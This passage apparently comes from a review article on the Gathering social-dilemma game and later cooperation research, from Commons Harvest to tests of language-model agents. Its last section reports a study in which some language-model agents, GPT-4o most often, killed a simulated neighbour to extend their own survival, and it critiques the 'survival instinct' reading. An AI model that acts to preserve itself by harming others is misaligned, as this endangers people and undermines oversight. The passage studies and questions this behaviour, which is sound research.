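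A possible defense of the tables is that the group measured the payoffs by playing trained agents against each other, so the numbers already reflect the agents' skill. In the earlier worked example, apples return after 15 frames and the removal time is 25. An attacker that needs six frames to land two hits faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a clumsier attacker needs 15, attacking a peaceful rival yields 12.5 apples per cycle, compared with 13.3 for leaving it alone. Shooting back at an aggressive rival yields 6.25, compared with 7.5 for just picking apples. This attacker no longer faces a dilemma, even though the timers are the same. A separate table for each network size might therefore show more temptation to attack as the networks grow, and the two games would no longer look identical.

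But someone has to train the larger networks before filling in that table, so the table can record the effect but not predict it. The reply does show that the group's comparison was less strict than it sounds. Wolfpack produced Chicken and Stag Hunt as well as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the group didn't match the two games payoff for payoff before changing the networks. A stricter test would find a setting of each game with nearly the same four payoffs, and enlarge the networks only in those settings.

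## How later research on cooperation used the game

Researchers who took up Gathering after it appeared in 2017 mostly changed how the apples grow, what kind of agent plays, or what an agent stands to lose, rather than the game's payoff tables. Later that year, three of the five original authors helped change how the apples grow, and in their version the beam ended up protecting the apples.

### Apples that may never grow back

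In the original game, a picked apple always comes back after a fixed time, so agents can't permanently deplete the supply. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues changed this rule in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In their game, which later researchers call Commons Harvest, an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby, and it regrows faster when there are more of them. Once agents have stripped an area, no apples grow there for the rest of the episode.

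Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reused the game in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* and reported how fast apples regrow in their version. When three or more apples lie within two squares of an empty cell, an apple has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing there at each step, which takes 20 steps on average. With only one apple nearby, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent and the average wait rises to 200 steps.

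An invented example shows why agents overpick. Suppose that leaving one apple in place lets three more grow. An agent alone in the orchard gives up one apple and gets three. If twelve agents share the new apples equally, the agent that left the apple gives up one and gets a quarter of one, although the group gains two.

The beam stays in the game, but one hit is enough to put an agent out of play for 25 steps. As before, each agent has its own deep Q-network and learns separately. Scores for individual agents say little about how a large group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four group measures, which later researchers have widely reused:

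- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In symbols, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is agent i's total for the episode. E is 1 when all agents collect the same amount, and 1/N when one agent takes everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A harvest spread evenly over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a group that strips the field early scores less.
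- Peace is the average number of agents in play. A group of twelve scores 12 if nobody tags anybody.

Training went through three phases. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, agents learned to walk towards areas where apples were denser and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at picking that they emptied the field about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

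From about episode 1,500, agents learned that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival leaves more for themselves. They then began tagging each other at higher and higher levels of abundance. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above where they had started. Because some agents were always out of play, fewer were picking at once and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably.

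In February 2017, newspapers described agents that were peaceful until the fruit ran low. This result fits that story better than the original experiment does, because a single group went from peace to conflict after its apples ran out. But the agents had caused the shortage themselves, and the change took hundreds of episodes of training.

In a second experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and left enough apples there to regrow. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did. It in effect owned its patch, so it had a reason to hold back because it would get the later apples itself.

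This kind of ownership preserved apples but did not divide them evenly. When all agents could tag and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the rewards for a long time. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging, however many others tagged. The group's average return was highest when seven agents did not tag, so individual incentives led to more tagging than was best for the group.

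The benefit depends on having too many agents for the available apples. Anything else that kept some of them away would presumably help too, and Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that real communities bargain and appeal to local officials, which their agents can't do. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) point out that sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint, and they try an alternative. Their agents form opinions of the others they see, pass these on to their neighbours, and receive rewards that depend partly on their own reputation. With gossip, agents collected more apples and played more peacefully.

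*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* and *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2021) both use the name "Gathering" for a different game, Commons Harvest. Readers need to know which game a paper uses, because aggression can help the group in Commons Harvest but only wastes the group's time in the original Gathering game.

### Building cooperation in

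Other researchers looked for ways to make agents cooperate. Wang and colleagues kept the original rules but gave agents a record of the rival's recent behavior, which the 2017 agents lacked. A separate network uses the last 50 frames to estimate how cooperative the rival is, based mainly on how often the rival fires. The agent then chooses a policy slightly more cooperative than the rival appears to be.

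Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both began by attacking. Against a rival that kept switching between cooperation and attack, the agent scored more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair scored more than they would have if the agent had always attacked. The experiment shows that conditional cooperation works in Gathering, but not that selfish learners would discover it, because the researchers designed the agents to reciprocate.

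Hughes and colleagues changed what agents want. They used Commons Harvest and a second game, Cleanup, in which apples grow only while somebody cleans a river. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics that makes inequality unpleasant:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is an agent's own recent reward and uᵢ is what it learns to maximise. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term for earning more. The group compares these penalties to envy and guilt, though both are just numbers subtracted from a reward. In these games, an agent hit by the beam loses 50 points instead of being removed, and the agent that fired loses 1.

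In Commons Harvest, one agent in five with a strong α term was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that overpicked. The fines also wiped out much of the group's total score. In Cleanup, the β term worked better, but only when most of the group had it.

Games of this kind became standard research tools when *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of more than 80 test scenarios, including social dilemmas. Melting Pot tests how trained agents handle situations they haven't met before. An agent's surroundings include the other agents, so training new partners is an easy way to create new situations.

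*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which argues for making cooperation a research field of its own, cites the Gathering paper in passing as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to move away from games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and towards social dilemmas. By their rough count, work on purely conflicting interests received 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers, but only 2 per cent of those in economics papers.

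Their agenda lists four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. The original Gathering has no messages, promises or institutions, so it presents the problem of cooperation but leaves out most of the solutions they had in mind. Leibo, who wrote the agenda with Graepel and others, also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

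### Programs written by language models

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (March 2026), Víctor Gallego of the Spanish company Komorebi AI Technologies had the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs to play Gathering, rather than play it themselves. All ten agents in a game run the same program.

Each model revised its program three times. In some runs its only feedback was the average score per agent, and in others it also saw the four group measures. Either way, its instructions were to maximise the score per agent. The averages were:

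| Player | Efficiency (apples per step, ten agents) | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with group measures | 4.59 | 0.97 |
| Gemini, score only | 4.58 | 0.97 |
| Gemini, first attempt | 3.71 | 0.79 |
| Claude, with group measures | 3.53 | 0.84 |
| Claude, score only | 3.47 | 0.72 |
| Claude, first attempt | 1.85 | 0.52 |
| Program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Simple Q-learner | 0.77 | 0.83 |

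With about 120 apple cells and a respawn time of 25 steps, the map can produce roughly 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's best programs collected nearly all of them. The nearest-apple program probably does badly because several agents keep walking to the same apple.

The comparison with the learner favors the programs, which can read the state of the entire grid and call ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming. The learner is also much simpler than the deep Q-networks of 2017, so its score of 0.77 is a poor guide to what trained neural networks could do.

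Gallego also read the code. With the group measures as feedback, the models wrote programs that gave each agent the cells closest to it and never attacked. With the score alone, they wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted moves. The scores give little evidence that the peaceful programs were better. Gemini did equally well with either kind of feedback. Claude's average rose by less than 2 per cent with the group measures, and its results with them ranged from 1.60 to 4.58.

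Sustainability, one of the four measures, is nearly useless here. Apples regrow on a timer and can't run out for good, so any group that picks at a steady rate scores about 500. The simple learner had the highest score, 508, even though it collected the fewest apples.

A larger problem, as Gallego (2026) states in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, is that one program controls every agent in this version, which removes the individual temptation to defect that makes the game a dilemma. If only one of two agents attacks, a program judged by the average payoff gets (T + S)/2, which is less than R under the condition 2R > T + S. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers given at the start, the program gets 2 if one agent attacks and 3 if neither does.

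In that second study, from May 2026, another AI agent redesigned the prompts and tools that the program-writing models used. Four agents played Gathering, and all four runs ended between 2.47 and 2.52 apples per step, after starting as low as 0.03. Gallego notes that short-sighted code can still make agents behave as if they were in a dilemma, and that the original set-up did produce such behaviour. Fixing that behaviour, though, is more a matter of coordinating the agents than of getting rivals to trust each other.

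### Separate agents in one orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), which Leibo co-wrote, returns to agents with separate interests. One of its two games, OpenHarvest, builds on Commons Harvest. Each of its five agents is a language model that chooses its own moves, sees only its own surroundings and score, and can't send messages to the others.

The game also has hidden rules. Apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, which determine how many points an apple is worth and how quickly its cell regrows. There are about 60 million possible sets of rules. A team plays five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. Each agent carries short notes from one trial to the next, so it can learn from experience even though its underlying model doesn't change.

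Guo and colleagues tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model. Every team exhausted the orchard before the end of every trial. Most did so early and scored about the same as a simple script that eats apples as fast as it can. The teams kept learning which apples were worth most, but their orchards didn't last any longer.

Unlike the other teams, the Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and they kept the orchard going much longer. They did best in the second trial. From the third on, almost all of them concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

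In a mixed team with four other models, Claude stopped holding back entirely. The orchard ran out as quickly as it did for those models' own teams, and Claude's score fell to their level. Claude wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The same thing happens in the invented example above, where an agent that holds back bears the whole loss and gets only a share of the benefit. The lone tagger in Perolat and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem by keeping the others away from its patch.

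Claude behaved differently in the study's version of Cleanup, where it kept cleaning the river while two of its teammates almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, though Claude's own score suffered. A single agent can keep the river usable by cleaning it, but its restraint in picking apples can't stop four others from emptying an orchard. A model's behavior in one dilemma is therefore a weak guide to its behavior in another, even with the same teammates.

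Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three combinations of map and rules. Their main results concern restraint, which they measured by how long the orchard lasted, how much the agents earned and how equal their earnings were. These results don't show whether scarcity makes language models aggressive.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) comes closer to that question, though its simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents competing for food, rather than on Gathering. The agents use energy with every action and die when it runs out. They can share energy, or kill another agent and take what it has.

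In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still uses one unit per step, so each had about 20 steps to live. An agent could roughly double that time by killing its neighbour at once, but it would still die unless help came from outside.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording. Five of the eight models never attacked. One of these, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials with the original wording and in every trial with the added sentence.

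These percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only six trials per condition. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads fit that number of trials. GPT-4o's fall would then be from attacks in five of six trials to attacks in one of six. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still turn up about 8 per cent of the time. The paper's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also inconsistent. The table shows attacks in half the trials with the original wording and none with the added sentence, while the text describes the reverse.

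Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of "genuine survival instincts" that the models picked up from human writing, and warn that larger models are more aggressive. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked. The researchers also told every agent in its instructions that it would die without energy and could get some by killing others. A model trained on human stories may have been continuing a familiar one. The effect of the added sentence, if it is real, fits that explanation at least as well as it fits an instinct. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models had formed goals or were matching patterns.

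All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The two-agent test was also run only with no food, while the 2017 experiment compared many levels of scarcity under the same rules. In the 2017 experiment, a tagged agent lost only some time with the apples, but agents in the two-agent test had to choose between killing and probably dying. Even if the attack rate were reliable, we could infer little from it about how a model behaves when food is merely short.
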